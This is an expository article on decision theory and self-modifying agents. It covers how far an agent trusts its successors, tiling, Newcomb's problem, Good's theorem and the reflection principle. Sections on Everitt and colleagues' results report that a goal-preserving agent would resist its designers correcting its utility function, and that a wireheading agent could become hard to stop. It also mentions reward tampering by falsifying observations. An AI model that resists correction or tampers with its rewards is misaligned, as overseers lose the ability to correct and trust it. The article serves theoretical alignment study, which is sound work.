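# Decision theory and an agent's trust in its successors

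## What it means for an agent to trust its successor

Decision theory studies which action a rational agent should take, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers and economists have mostly applied it to actions on the outside world, such as placing a bet or buying a house. But an agent may also be able to act on itself. A program with access to its own source code can edit that code, and a person can sign a contract that binds them next year. Such actions shape the agent who will make later choices, and a theory developed for actions on the outside world may not handle them well.

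Suppose an agent runs the pumps of a reservoir and wants the reservoir full on as many days as possible. Tonight it can rewrite its own code, and tomorrow the pumps will obey whatever code it leaves in place. It has reason to rewrite the code if it thinks tomorrow's agent will fill the reservoir badly, or will be clever but might have some other aim. Even if it expects tomorrow's agent to share its aim and reason well, it may still see an advantage in a different successor, because somebody else is going to inspect the code and react to the kind of agent it describes. Whether that last case should worry a rational agent depends on what rational choice is, which is disputed.

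### Successors, trust and tiling

A successor is a later agent that an agent builds, or becomes through self-modification or the passage of time. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes how it will respond to some later situation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes this precise by describing an agent by its policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, with the agent's memories counted as part of what it observes. A self-modifying action overwrites some of the policy's entries. One entry for the pump agent might be "if the inflow gauge shows zero, start pump two", and tonight's edit might replace it with "if the inflow gauge shows zero, wait an hour".

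Demski and colleagues distinguish two things that people ordinarily call "an agent". An agent-moment is the agent at the specific time it makes a single decision. An agent-over-time is a collection of agent-moments that share one identity. Tonight's agent and tomorrow's are two agent-moments, and the agent that has run the reservoir all year is the agent-over-time. Trust is a relation between two agent-moments, a trustor and a trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity.

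Trust in this sense requires less than everyday trust, and it depends on which modifications are available. If tonight's agent expects the unedited code to keep the reservoir full on 95 of the next 100 days, and expects the only available patch to do so on 90, it trusts its successor. If a second patch becomes available that it expects to keep the reservoir full on 97 days, it no longer trusts its successor, although nothing about tomorrow's agent has changed. Trust also requires only that the agent not prefer a modification, so an indifferent agent counts as trusting. A proof of trust therefore doesn't show that the agent would make an effort to protect its successor from a change. The preference also depends on the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong, so a badly mistaken agent can trust a successor that will drain the reservoir.

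Tiling extends the idea from one pair of moments to a whole sequence. A set of properties tiles when agents that have them are not motivated to remove them from their successors, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, uses the verb slightly differently, for agents that license the construction of successors similar to themselves. Soares writes about agents that act on proofs, which need a positive reason to approve a successor, whereas Demski and colleagues require only that an agent have no motive to interfere with its successor.

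A desirable property seldom tiles by itself. For example, the pump agent logs every decision, but whether tomorrow's agent does so depends on whether tonight's agent sees any reason to delete the logging routine. That depends on the agent's aims, beliefs and way of choosing, which must also persist for the argument to hold the following night. Demski and colleagues therefore usually ask whether a whole abstract description of an agent tiles, leaving out details such as the hardware, so long as the hardware runs the software faithfully.

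Such a description includes the agent's decision theory, the rule that determines which action or policy is rational given its beliefs and preferences. A decision theory is reflectively stable when an agent following it would not choose to replace it with another. This is separate from having stable goals. The pump agent could always want a full reservoir and still replace the rule it uses to pursue that goal.

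### Why building a successor resembles staying the same

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) hold that there is no deep difference between handing a task to a newly built machine and going to sleep and resuming the task in the morning. They explain this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. Because he is outside the game, he can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy lives inside her environment and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. Her future self is an object that her present actions will affect, and so is any robot she builds. In both cases she has to judge how a future object will behave, and she can alter it first.

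The definition of trust involves two agent-moments and a set of possible modifications, but the two moments do not have to belong to one agent-over-time. So Demski and colleagues apply it both to a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system and to an AI system deciding whether to let people make their own choices.

Building a successor still differs in practice from persisting. An agent that persists already has its present goals in place, but one that builds a new agent must convey its goals to it. Demski and Garrabrant note that this is hard for an agent that cannot write out exactly what it wants, and they compare it to royal succession or to founding an organisation meant to keep its purpose. The initial agent decides exactly what its successor will be, which in one sense gives it all the power. In another sense a much more intelligent successor holds all the power, so the initial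 agent should obtain any guarantee it wants before the handover.

### Expected utility and three theories of choice

Whether tonight's agent prefers to edit its successor depends on how it ranks actions. The standard method is to rank them by expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it values that outcome. It then multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome and adds up the results. An even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 50, so the agent prefers a certain 60. The theories below all use this calculation but differ in which probabilities they put into it.

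Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. To evaluate an action, the agent holds fixed everything the action cannot influence, especially the past, and considers what the action would cause.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the action that would have the highest expected utility if the agent learned it had taken that action. An action can be evidence about things it did not cause.

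Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the response to each observation that looks best according to its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. CDT and EDT are updateful, meaning that they evaluate actions using beliefs that take in what the agent has observed. For example, an agent might deter a rival by threatening retaliation that would also harm the agent itself. If the rival attacks anyway, retaliating would only make the agent worse off, so an agent that follows CDT or EDT will not do it. An agent that follows UDT will retaliate if it would have wanted to commit to retaliation beforehand.

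CDT and EDT lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a highly reliable predictor forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and nothing if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

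| | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows CDT compares the entries within each column. Its action can't change whether the money is already in the box, so it uses the same probability of a full box for both actions. If that probability is one half, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more at any other probability too, so the agent takes both boxes.

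In EDT, the probability varies with the action, because the choice is evidence about the forecast. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. So the agent takes one box. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. UDT gives the same answer here, because the agent observes nothing before choosing that would create a relevant difference between its updated beliefs and its prior.

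One-boxers in Newcomb's problem point out that agents like them end up richer. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. The dispute continues in new papers such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026). Winning the million dollars doesn't settle the matter in favour of EDT, which has trouble with the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise a person who would enjoy smoking to abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to remove it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a close relative of UDT in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. They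 argue that it does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem and better than EDT in the smoking lesion problem.

Newcomblike problems are decision problems in which part of the environment depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's choice. They matter for successors because a predictor may forecast tomorrow's choice by examining tonight's code. An edit made tonight would then affect both the forecast and the choice.

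### Why the trustor cannot rely on prediction

According to the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, an agent must base its trust in a successor on abstract facts about it, because the agent cannot predict the successor's particular actions in advance. The agent therefore cannot vet its successor by working out what it will do in every situation and looking for mistakes. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the reason in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Agents build smarter successors to find actions they would have missed themselves, and an agent that could list those actions could simply take them.

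An agent may still be able to predict some successors completely, such as a copy that is useful only because it stands next to a different pump. But the principle rules out a theory of trust that works only for successors of that sort. Even tomorrow's version of the same agent will have seen new gauge readings and had another day to think, so today's agent may not be able to predict everything it will do.

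People often trust an agent without predicting its individual actions. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route and leaves the individual steps to their later self. An Alignment Forum article, *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its makers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good grounds to believe that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. In formal work, this idea becomes a restriction on the trustor, which may reason that every action its successor takes will have a certain property but may not reason from a list of those actions.

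Standard decision theory has trouble expressing trust in a successor whose exact actions the agent cannot predict. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its successor will choose rationally, it can deduce the successor's optimal policy, and its abstract belief becomes an exact prediction. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the usual expected utility framework fails to reflect the Vingean principle. For that reason, much of the early work turned to agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. These agents face the Löbian obstacle, a new difficulty in which they fail to approve a successor that uses the same proof system.

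### Three answers

An agent that wants to judge its successor therefore needs abstract grounds for trust. We can test three answers to the question of how much of those grounds a decision theory should provide.

An agent's trust in its successor might follow from the right decision theory. On this view, philosophers first establish how a rational agent chooses, then derive, under suitable assumptions about the environment, that such an agent has no reason to alter its successor. UDT is the natural candidate. A UDT agent already does what it would have wanted to commit to, so intuitively it should have no use for commitments, and rewriting itself is a way of committing. The post *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* describes a UDT-style agent that reproduces itself, given the right tie-breaking rule, and also handles Newcomb's problem. An optimist could call this a solution to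 tiling through decision theory, although the post's author finds it unsatisfactory.

Conversely, self-modification can serve as a test that a decision theory must pass. Demski and colleagues observe that a theory which recommends switching to a different theory is "in some sense inconsistent". They treat tiling as a condition of rationality, a rather strict one that CDT fails in Newcomb's problem. Someone who accepts this condition can reject any theory that an agent would abandon if it could, without first settling whether one-boxing or two-boxing is rational.

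Decision theory and trust in a successor may be separate problems. A decision theory says how to rank actions given certain beliefs, while trust in a smarter successor depends on how an agent can come to hold justified beliefs about reasoning it cannot reproduce. Progress on one might then not help with the other. An agent could be right about Newcomb's problem and have no idea how to vet its successor's reasoning, or the reverse. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, puts decision theory and Vingean reflection under separate headings, though dividing the work this way doesn't imply that the problems are independent.

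## When an ordinary expected-utility agent leaves its successor unchanged

The three answers differ on how much decision theory contributes to trust, so we start with a case in which the decision theories agree. Suppose nobody inspects the pump agent's code, predicts its choices or runs a copy of it, and the environment responds only to what the pumps do. An agent that maximises expected utility then has good reason to leave its successor alone if it believes the successor will learn properly, choose well and keep the same aims. This holds whether the agent would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

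### Free information never lowers expected utility

Tomorrow's agent will usually know more than tonight's, because it will have read tomorrow's gauges. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent maximising expected utility can never expect to do better by deciding before it receives free information. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, names an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson as forerunners of this result.

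To state the theorem, let s stand for a state of the world, e for a possible result of an observation, and a for an action. U(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in state s, and P(s, e) is the prior probability that the state is s and the result is e. Now define

G(e, a) = Σₛ P(s, e) × U(a, s).

This is the part of action a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is e. An agent that decides now must pick one action for all results, so the best it can get is maxₐ Σₑ G(e, a). An agent that looks first can pick a different action after each result, and it gets Σₑ maxₐ G(e, a). (After seeing e it maximises its updated expected utility, which is G(e, a) divided by the probability of e, so the same action comes out on top.) Good's theorem is the inequality

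Σₑ maxₐ G(e, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ G(e, a).

The proof takes two lines. Let b be the best action for an agent that decides now.

- For every result e, maxₐ G(e, a) ≥ G(e, b).
- Adding over all results, Σₑ maxₐ G(e, a) ≥ Σₑ G(e, b) = maxₐ Σₑ G(e, a).

For example, suppose an agent can accept or decline a bet that pays $10 if a coin landed heads and costs $10 if it landed tails. Without further information, accepting and declining are both worth $0. Now suppose the agent first sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. If the signal is "heads", accepting is worth 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $10, or $6. If the signal is "tails", accepting would be worth −$6, so the agent declines and gets $0. Each signal has probability one half, so the decision is worth $3 with the signal and $0 without it.

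The two sides of the inequality are equal when no result would change the agent's choice. If the bet paid $100 on heads and still cost $10 on tails, accepting would be worth $12 even after a signal of "tails". The agent would accept the bet whatever the signal, so the signal would be worth nothing.

### From information to trust

Good's theorem compares an informed choice with a single action fixed in advance. An agent that can edit its successor has more options, because it can write a separate instruction for every observation, but the same proof covers these edits. Suppose tonight's agent rewrites the code so that tomorrow's agent takes some action f(e) after each result e. The rewritten policy is worth Σₑ G(e, f(e)), and no term in that sum can exceed maxₐ G(e, a), which is what the unedited successor gets. The successor therefore already makes the choices that tonight's agent would have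 programmed into it. In the coin example, the agent has four policies: always accept ($0), always decline ($0), do the opposite of the signal (−$3) and follow the signal ($3), which is what the unedited successor does.

This also explains why the choice of decision theory makes no difference here. UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, so it maximises Σₑ G(e, f(e)) over all policies f. It can maximise each term separately by choosing the best action after each observation, which is what an updateful agent does. CDT and EDT also agree with each other, because the action carries no evidence about the state beyond what the agent has already observed. The argument fails if the payoff after one result depends on what the agent would have done after another, as in counterfactual mugging, where more information can leave the agent worse off.

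The proof also depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms sets out with examples in *The Value of Knowledge*. Making the observation must not alter the thing observed, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lights a match to check that it's dry. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly on what it sees. A prisoner who expects his captor to insert a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of every result has no reason to welcome results. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will then choose the best action, unlike a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and picks the worst one. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that Good's conclusion is false without restrictions of this kind.

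Using U on both sides of the inequality also implicitly assumes that today's agent and tomorrow's have the same aims. If tomorrow's agent wanted to lose money, it would do the opposite of what the 80% signal indicates, so leaving it in charge would be worth −$3, and better information would make it more harmful.

The choice of theory starts to matter when the environment contains a predictor. Skyrms imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenter offers a look inside the opaque box before the choice, and the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. An agent that follows EDT will refuse to look, because after seeing the contents it would take both boxes, and taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, looking would reduce the agent's expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000. Skyrms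 shows that Good's theorem still holds for CDT, provided the information is free and tells the agent only about the state of the world.

### Deferring to a later opinion

An agent can't always list in advance what it might learn. It may glimpse something in poor light, or think about a problem for another day. Paul Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to uncertain evidence, which shifts an agent's probabilities without making any new proposition certain. Skyrms goes further and assumes nothing about what causes the change in belief. The theorem still holds if the agent regards the coming change as learning, which Skyrms expresses as a condition on the agent's present probabilities.

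Philosophers know this condition as the reflection principle. Bas van Fraassen (1995) had argued for it in an earlier paper, "Belief and the Will". In symbols, where q is any proposition and p is a set of probabilities the agent might have tomorrow,

P(q | tomorrow's probabilities are p) = p(q).

If the agent supposes that tomorrow it will be 80% confident that the coin landed heads, then on that supposition it should be 80% confident now. So today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. In the coin example this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. An agent that expects its confidence to rise on average should already be more confident. Skyrms also notes that if an agent violates the principle, someone who knows no more than the agent can offer it bets today and tomorrow that together guarantee it a loss.

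Ulysses sensibly violates the reflection principle. He expects the sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. Even supposing that he will give the danger a probability below 10% after hearing the song, he now thinks it is much more likely than that, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. According to van Fraassen, most of the examples raised against the principle resemble this story. We don't need to decide whether Ulysses is irrational in some technical sense to give an account of trust. He distrusts his successor because he expects its beliefs to be wrong, and he would have the same reason to bind himself under CDT, EDT or UDT.

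Good's theorem and the reflection principle are closely related. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that an agent defers to an expert if, for any decision, it would rather have the choice based on the expert's probabilities than pick an option using its own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert may be a wiser person or the agent's own later self. If the expert is certain that it is the expert, deferring in this sense is equivalent to satisfying the reflection principle.

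Many experts are not so certain. The best-informed person in a room may doubt that she is the best informed, and a later self may be unable to tell exactly how confident it is. Dorst and colleagues call such experts modest. The reflection principle cannot apply to them. If you suppose that the expert's opinions are p, you are certain that they are p. A modest expert with opinions p is not certain of this, so you cannot adopt all of p.

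Suppose the pump agent has a modest successor. (The numbers come from a two-state example that Dorst and colleagues use.) Tonight's agent thinks the river is as likely to rise as not. If the river is going to rise, tomorrow's agent will be 90% confident that it will, and if it isn't, tomorrow's agent will be 80% confident that it won't. Tomorrow's agent is closer to the truth in both cases, so tonight's agent would rather let it decide. Yet the reflection principle fails. On the supposition that tomorrow's agent will be 90% confident of a rise, tonight's agent is certain of a rise, because tomorrow's agent will be that confident only if the river is going to rise.

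Some philosophers have tried to repair the principle by saying you should adopt the opinions the expert would hold after learning what its own opinions are. Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too weak. In a variant of the example, tomorrow's agent will be 80% confident of whichever outcome is false. If it learned its own level of confidence, it could work out the truth, so the repaired principle is satisfied. But it will not learn this, so it will lose every even-odds bet on the river. Dorst and colleagues instead propose a principle called Total Trust, which says that for any uncertain quantity, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. They prove that this is equivalent to preferring that the expert decide.

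An agent that is willing to let a modest successor decide may still want to modify it. Suppose somebody will offer tomorrow's agent a bet that pays $10 if the river rises and costs $150 if it doesn't. Tomorrow's agent will decline in either case, since even at 90% confidence it expects to lose $6. But tonight's agent could add a patch that accepts the bet whenever the successor's stored probability of a rise is 90%. The patched agent would win $10 exactly when the river rises, so the patch is worth $5 tonight. Tonight's agent would therefore rather let its successor decide than pick a fixed action itself, but would rather install the patch than do either. If the patch is available, tonight's agent doesn't trust its successor in the sense of Demski and colleagues. Such patches are ruled out where the reflection principle holds, because an agent that already agrees with its successor's opinions,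 whatever they turn out to be, gains nothing by making the successor respond to them differently.

### Agents that can change their own goals

So far the successor's aims have stayed fixed, but an agent that can edit its own code may be able to edit its utility function too. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions keep pursuing them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a version of this argument and identify agent designs for which the argument fails.

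In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent and its environment take turns. Each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. The agent then observes a percept from the environment, and the new policy chooses the next action. The original policy therefore directly controls only the first action. In a variant of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, and its next policy is whichever one is optimal for that function. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ). The model assumes that the agent can make essentially any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real agent could do but makes a proof of safety stronger.

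They judge performance by the utility function the agent started with. How well an agent performs depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future, and on whether it realises that a new policy will make its later choices. They define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but evaluates the future as if its current policy would go on making the choices.
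- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and takes into account that whatever policy it installs will make the later choices.

Suppose the pump agent's utility function gives 0.8 a day for the reservoir levels it can maintain. γ is 0.9, so the maximum total is 10. The agent discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Today's pumping goes ahead whether or not it uses the command, but after the replacement it would have no reason to run the pumps, and the neglected reservoir would score 0.1 a day by the original function.

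| Agent | Value it assigns to leaving its code alone | Value it assigns to giving the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 |

The hedonistic agent gives the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to the constant function is an optimal policy for such an agent in any environment. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1, after which it no longer cares about winning. In the worst case, the altered agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and could be hard to stop.

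The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it sees neither harm nor benefit in it. It might therefore give the command by accident, much as a robot might drive into a rock without realising that the damage will affect its later decisions. An agent is typically ignorant in this way if its designers pictured it as standing outside its environment.

The realistic agent refuses, and the main theorem generalises this result. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, then at every later step, whatever percepts arrive, the action its current policy chooses has exactly the same value under the original utility function as the action its initial policy would have chosen. To prove this, suppose the agent is acting optimally at one step and is considering a new policy that would choose a suboptimal action after some percept. That percept has a positive probability,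 so installing the new policy has a lower expected utility than reinstalling the original one. An optimal agent therefore won't install it, so its policy at the next step is also optimal, and the same argument applies to each step after that.

The theorem still allows the agent to modify itself. It may swap its code for a faster version that behaves equally well, or for one that would behave badly only in situations that never come up. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies itself. But that doesn't rule out an agent picking a harmful option when it chooses between equally good ones, and Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, which might pick the harmful one. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks ties.

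### Why the edit itself must not matter

The theorem depends on an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence. The agent's utility, and its beliefs about what it will observe next, may depend on its past actions in the world and its past percepts, but not on which policies or utility functions it has installed. Under this assumption, for any agent that rewrites itself, we can describe another that never does but runs the pumps in exactly the same way in the same circumstances. The environment responds to both in the same way, so they have the same expected utility. Self-modification therefore can't gain the agent anything it couldn't get by acting differently.

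Now suppose a water company reads the agent's code tonight and pays a bonus if it finds a promise to release water during a drought. Two agents that run the pumps identically tonight may receive different payments because only one has installed the promise. The comparison no longer works, and a realistic agent may have good reason to rewrite itself. Everitt and colleagues describe modification-independence as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are protected. But the assumption matters a great deal to how trust relates to decision theory, because a predictor that examines the agent's code violates it. Later theorems instead use fairness assumptions, which allow an environment to respond to what an agent would do.

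Modification-independence also means that the realistic agent doesn't need a utility function that penalizes self-modification. It protects its goals because changing them would have bad consequences by its current standards. For the same reason, it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a utility function they specified wrongly. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will want to turn itself into an agent that stops learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the chessboard so that it reports a win, since that changes what the program observes and leaves its utility function intact.

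### When the agent makes mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but allows four kinds of imperfection. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or a discount factor that makes it too impatient. Or it may have all of these right but choose slightly suboptimal actions.

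With the first three imperfections, the agent's loss has a limit that doesn't grow over time. For example, if its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. The errors persist, but self-modification doesn't compound them, because the agent still optimises perfectly for what it believes and wants, and so doesn't install a successor that would do worse by those standards.

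Imperfect optimisation is different. Suppose the agent's initial choice, including its choice of successor, falls short of the best by at most ε in total discounted utility. Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss from step t onwards, as measured at step t, can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

and they construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of this limit. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. From step 67 on it is 10, so the agent may lose everything there was to gain.

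Discounting makes this possible. A loss of 10 that begins at step 67 is worth less than 0.01 when viewed from the first step, so an agent with a margin of error of 0.01 may install a chain of successors that behaves perfectly for 66 steps and then fails completely. In the construction, each policy installs the next, and every policy after a certain point chooses the worthless action. The more heavily the agent discounts the future, the faster its performance can deteriorate.

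Tětek and colleagues contrast this agent with one that cannot modify itself and stays within ε of optimal at every later step. Much of the contrast comes from requiring near-optimality at every step. A fixed policy can also take the date into account, so one that is nearly optimal only when judged from the first day could give up on day 67 in the same way. The danger comes from judging later choices only from the starting point. Self-modification makes this hard to avoid, because a nearly optimal agent may install a successor that is not nearly optimal.

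These are worst cases, and most agents with small errors may do much better. How much the losses matter depends on why the agent discounts the future. If it cares less about later steps, it has lost at most ε by its own standards. But if its designers care about the distant future and added the discount only to make planning easier, the later losses still matter to them. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, though they point out that its reasoning about those errors would be subject to the same errors.

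## How a decision theory can recommend its own replacement

An agent has reason to edit a successor that it expects to make mistakes or have different aims. It may also want to overrule a successor that shares its aims, holds accurate beliefs and optimises without error. This can happen when someone else reacts to the successor's action before the successor takes it.

### Editing before and after the prediction

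Suppose an agent that follows CDT learns tonight that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. The predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. If the agent leaves its code alone, tomorrow's agent will take both boxes. It can instead install a patch that will make tomorrow's agent take only the opaque box.

If the predictor will read the code at dawn, tonight's edit helps cause the prediction, and a CDT agent counts that effect like any other. If the predictor read the code yesterday, the edit can't affect the prediction, so the agent evaluates both options using the same fixed probability p that the opaque box is full.

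| | The predictor reads the code after the edit | The predictor has already read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Install the one-boxing patch | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Leave the code alone | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

If the predictor hasn't looked yet, the agent installs the patch, and would pay up to $979,000 to do so. If the predictor has already looked, the patch would cost the agent exactly $1,000 whatever p is, so it leaves its code alone and will probably find the opaque box empty. An agent that doesn't know whether the predictor has looked should install the patch unless it is almost certain that the predictor has. If q is the probability that the predictor hasn't looked yet, the patch's expected gain is q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000, which is positive whenever q is greater than 1 in 980.

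*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes this patch as a rewrite that leaves the agent's old rule in place except in Newcomb's problem. The agent follows CDT correctly when it installs the patch, so CDT itself leads the agent to stop following CDT. In the sense of trust that Demski and colleagues define, tonight's agent distrusts tomorrow's if the predictor has yet to read the code and trusts it if the predictor has finished, even though the unedited successor would take both boxes in either case.

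### A disagreement without a difference in aims

In Yudkowsky's telling, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he fears that the sirens' song will reverse his preferences. The agent here doesn't expect its preferences to change overnight. Both tonight and tomorrow, it would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000, and it has the same beliefs about how the predictor works. It favors different actions at the two times because tonight it can still affect the prediction, while tomorrow it can affect only whether it leaves with the extra $1,000.

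*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines an agent's optimisation target as its preferences together with its method for working out what would happen if it took each action. A CDT agent's target can change even if its preferences don't, because at each new moment the agent works out the effects of its actions from that moment onwards. The agent therefore expects to have a slightly different target tomorrow, and today it has reason to prevent that change.

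A causal decision theorist may deny that there is any inconsistency here. In the defence Yudkowsky sets out, the agent never reverses its preference between two outcomes. It binds itself in order to influence the predictor, much as a player in a game might make a visible promise to influence an opponent. Deciding early and deciding late have different effects, so it isn't surprising that the agent evaluates them differently.

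Yudkowsky replies that we should compare what the agents receive. A reliable predictor foresees a choice made on the spot as easily as a resolution made the night before, so both kinds of one-boxer receive the same amount. If the outcome doesn't depend on when the agent decides, an agent that pays to decide early wastes its money. A causal decision theorist will answer that the early decider caused the million to be there, while the late decider merely received it. Yudkowsky admits that this brings back the original dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

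He then constructs a case in which an EDT agent has the same trouble. In Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter gives half the subjects a soda that produces an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and the other half a soda that produces one for vanilla. Each subject then chooses an ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

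At the moment of choice, an EDT agent values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it picks chocolate. Before it drinks the soda, a commitment to either flavour is no evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so the agent would rather commit to vanilla. It could defend itself by saying that the choice provides different evidence at different times. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects this excuse should also reject the CDT agent's excuse that its choice has different effects at different times. His argument is an effective reply to a causal decision theorist who accuses EDT of inconsistency, but it has no force against someone who accepts both excuses.

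The question of trust doesn't depend on who is right in this argument, since each agent will bind its successor if it can. Yudkowsky's broader term, reflective inconsistency, covers any case in which an agent wishes it had a different decision algorithm. The underlying idea is older. Soares and Fallenstein credit Brian Skyrms with observing, in a 1982 paper on causal decision theory, that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. They also take from him the term "self-recommending", for a theory that recommends itself when an agent uses it to make that choice. Whether a theory that fails this test is wrong is a separate question.

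### Counterfactual mugging

An EDT agent has no use for the patch in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, because it already takes one box. That changes if both boxes are transparent. In this version the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to take only that box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that once the agent can see the money, its choice provides no further evidence about whether the money is there. An EDT agent will therefore take both boxes, just as a CDT agent will, and either can expect only $11,000. If they could commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000 whenever they see the million, they could expect $990,010. (The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs, the second box is empty and the agent is free to take the $1,000.)

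Counterfactual mugging is a harder case, because the agent has to hand over money and get nothing back. Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) with stakes of $100 and $10,000, and Demski and colleagues use a smaller version. Omega, a powerful being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 when asked, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

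| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | $100 | 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin has landed heads. A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying would only cause it to lose $10. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows how the coin landed, so paying would be evidence only of a loss.

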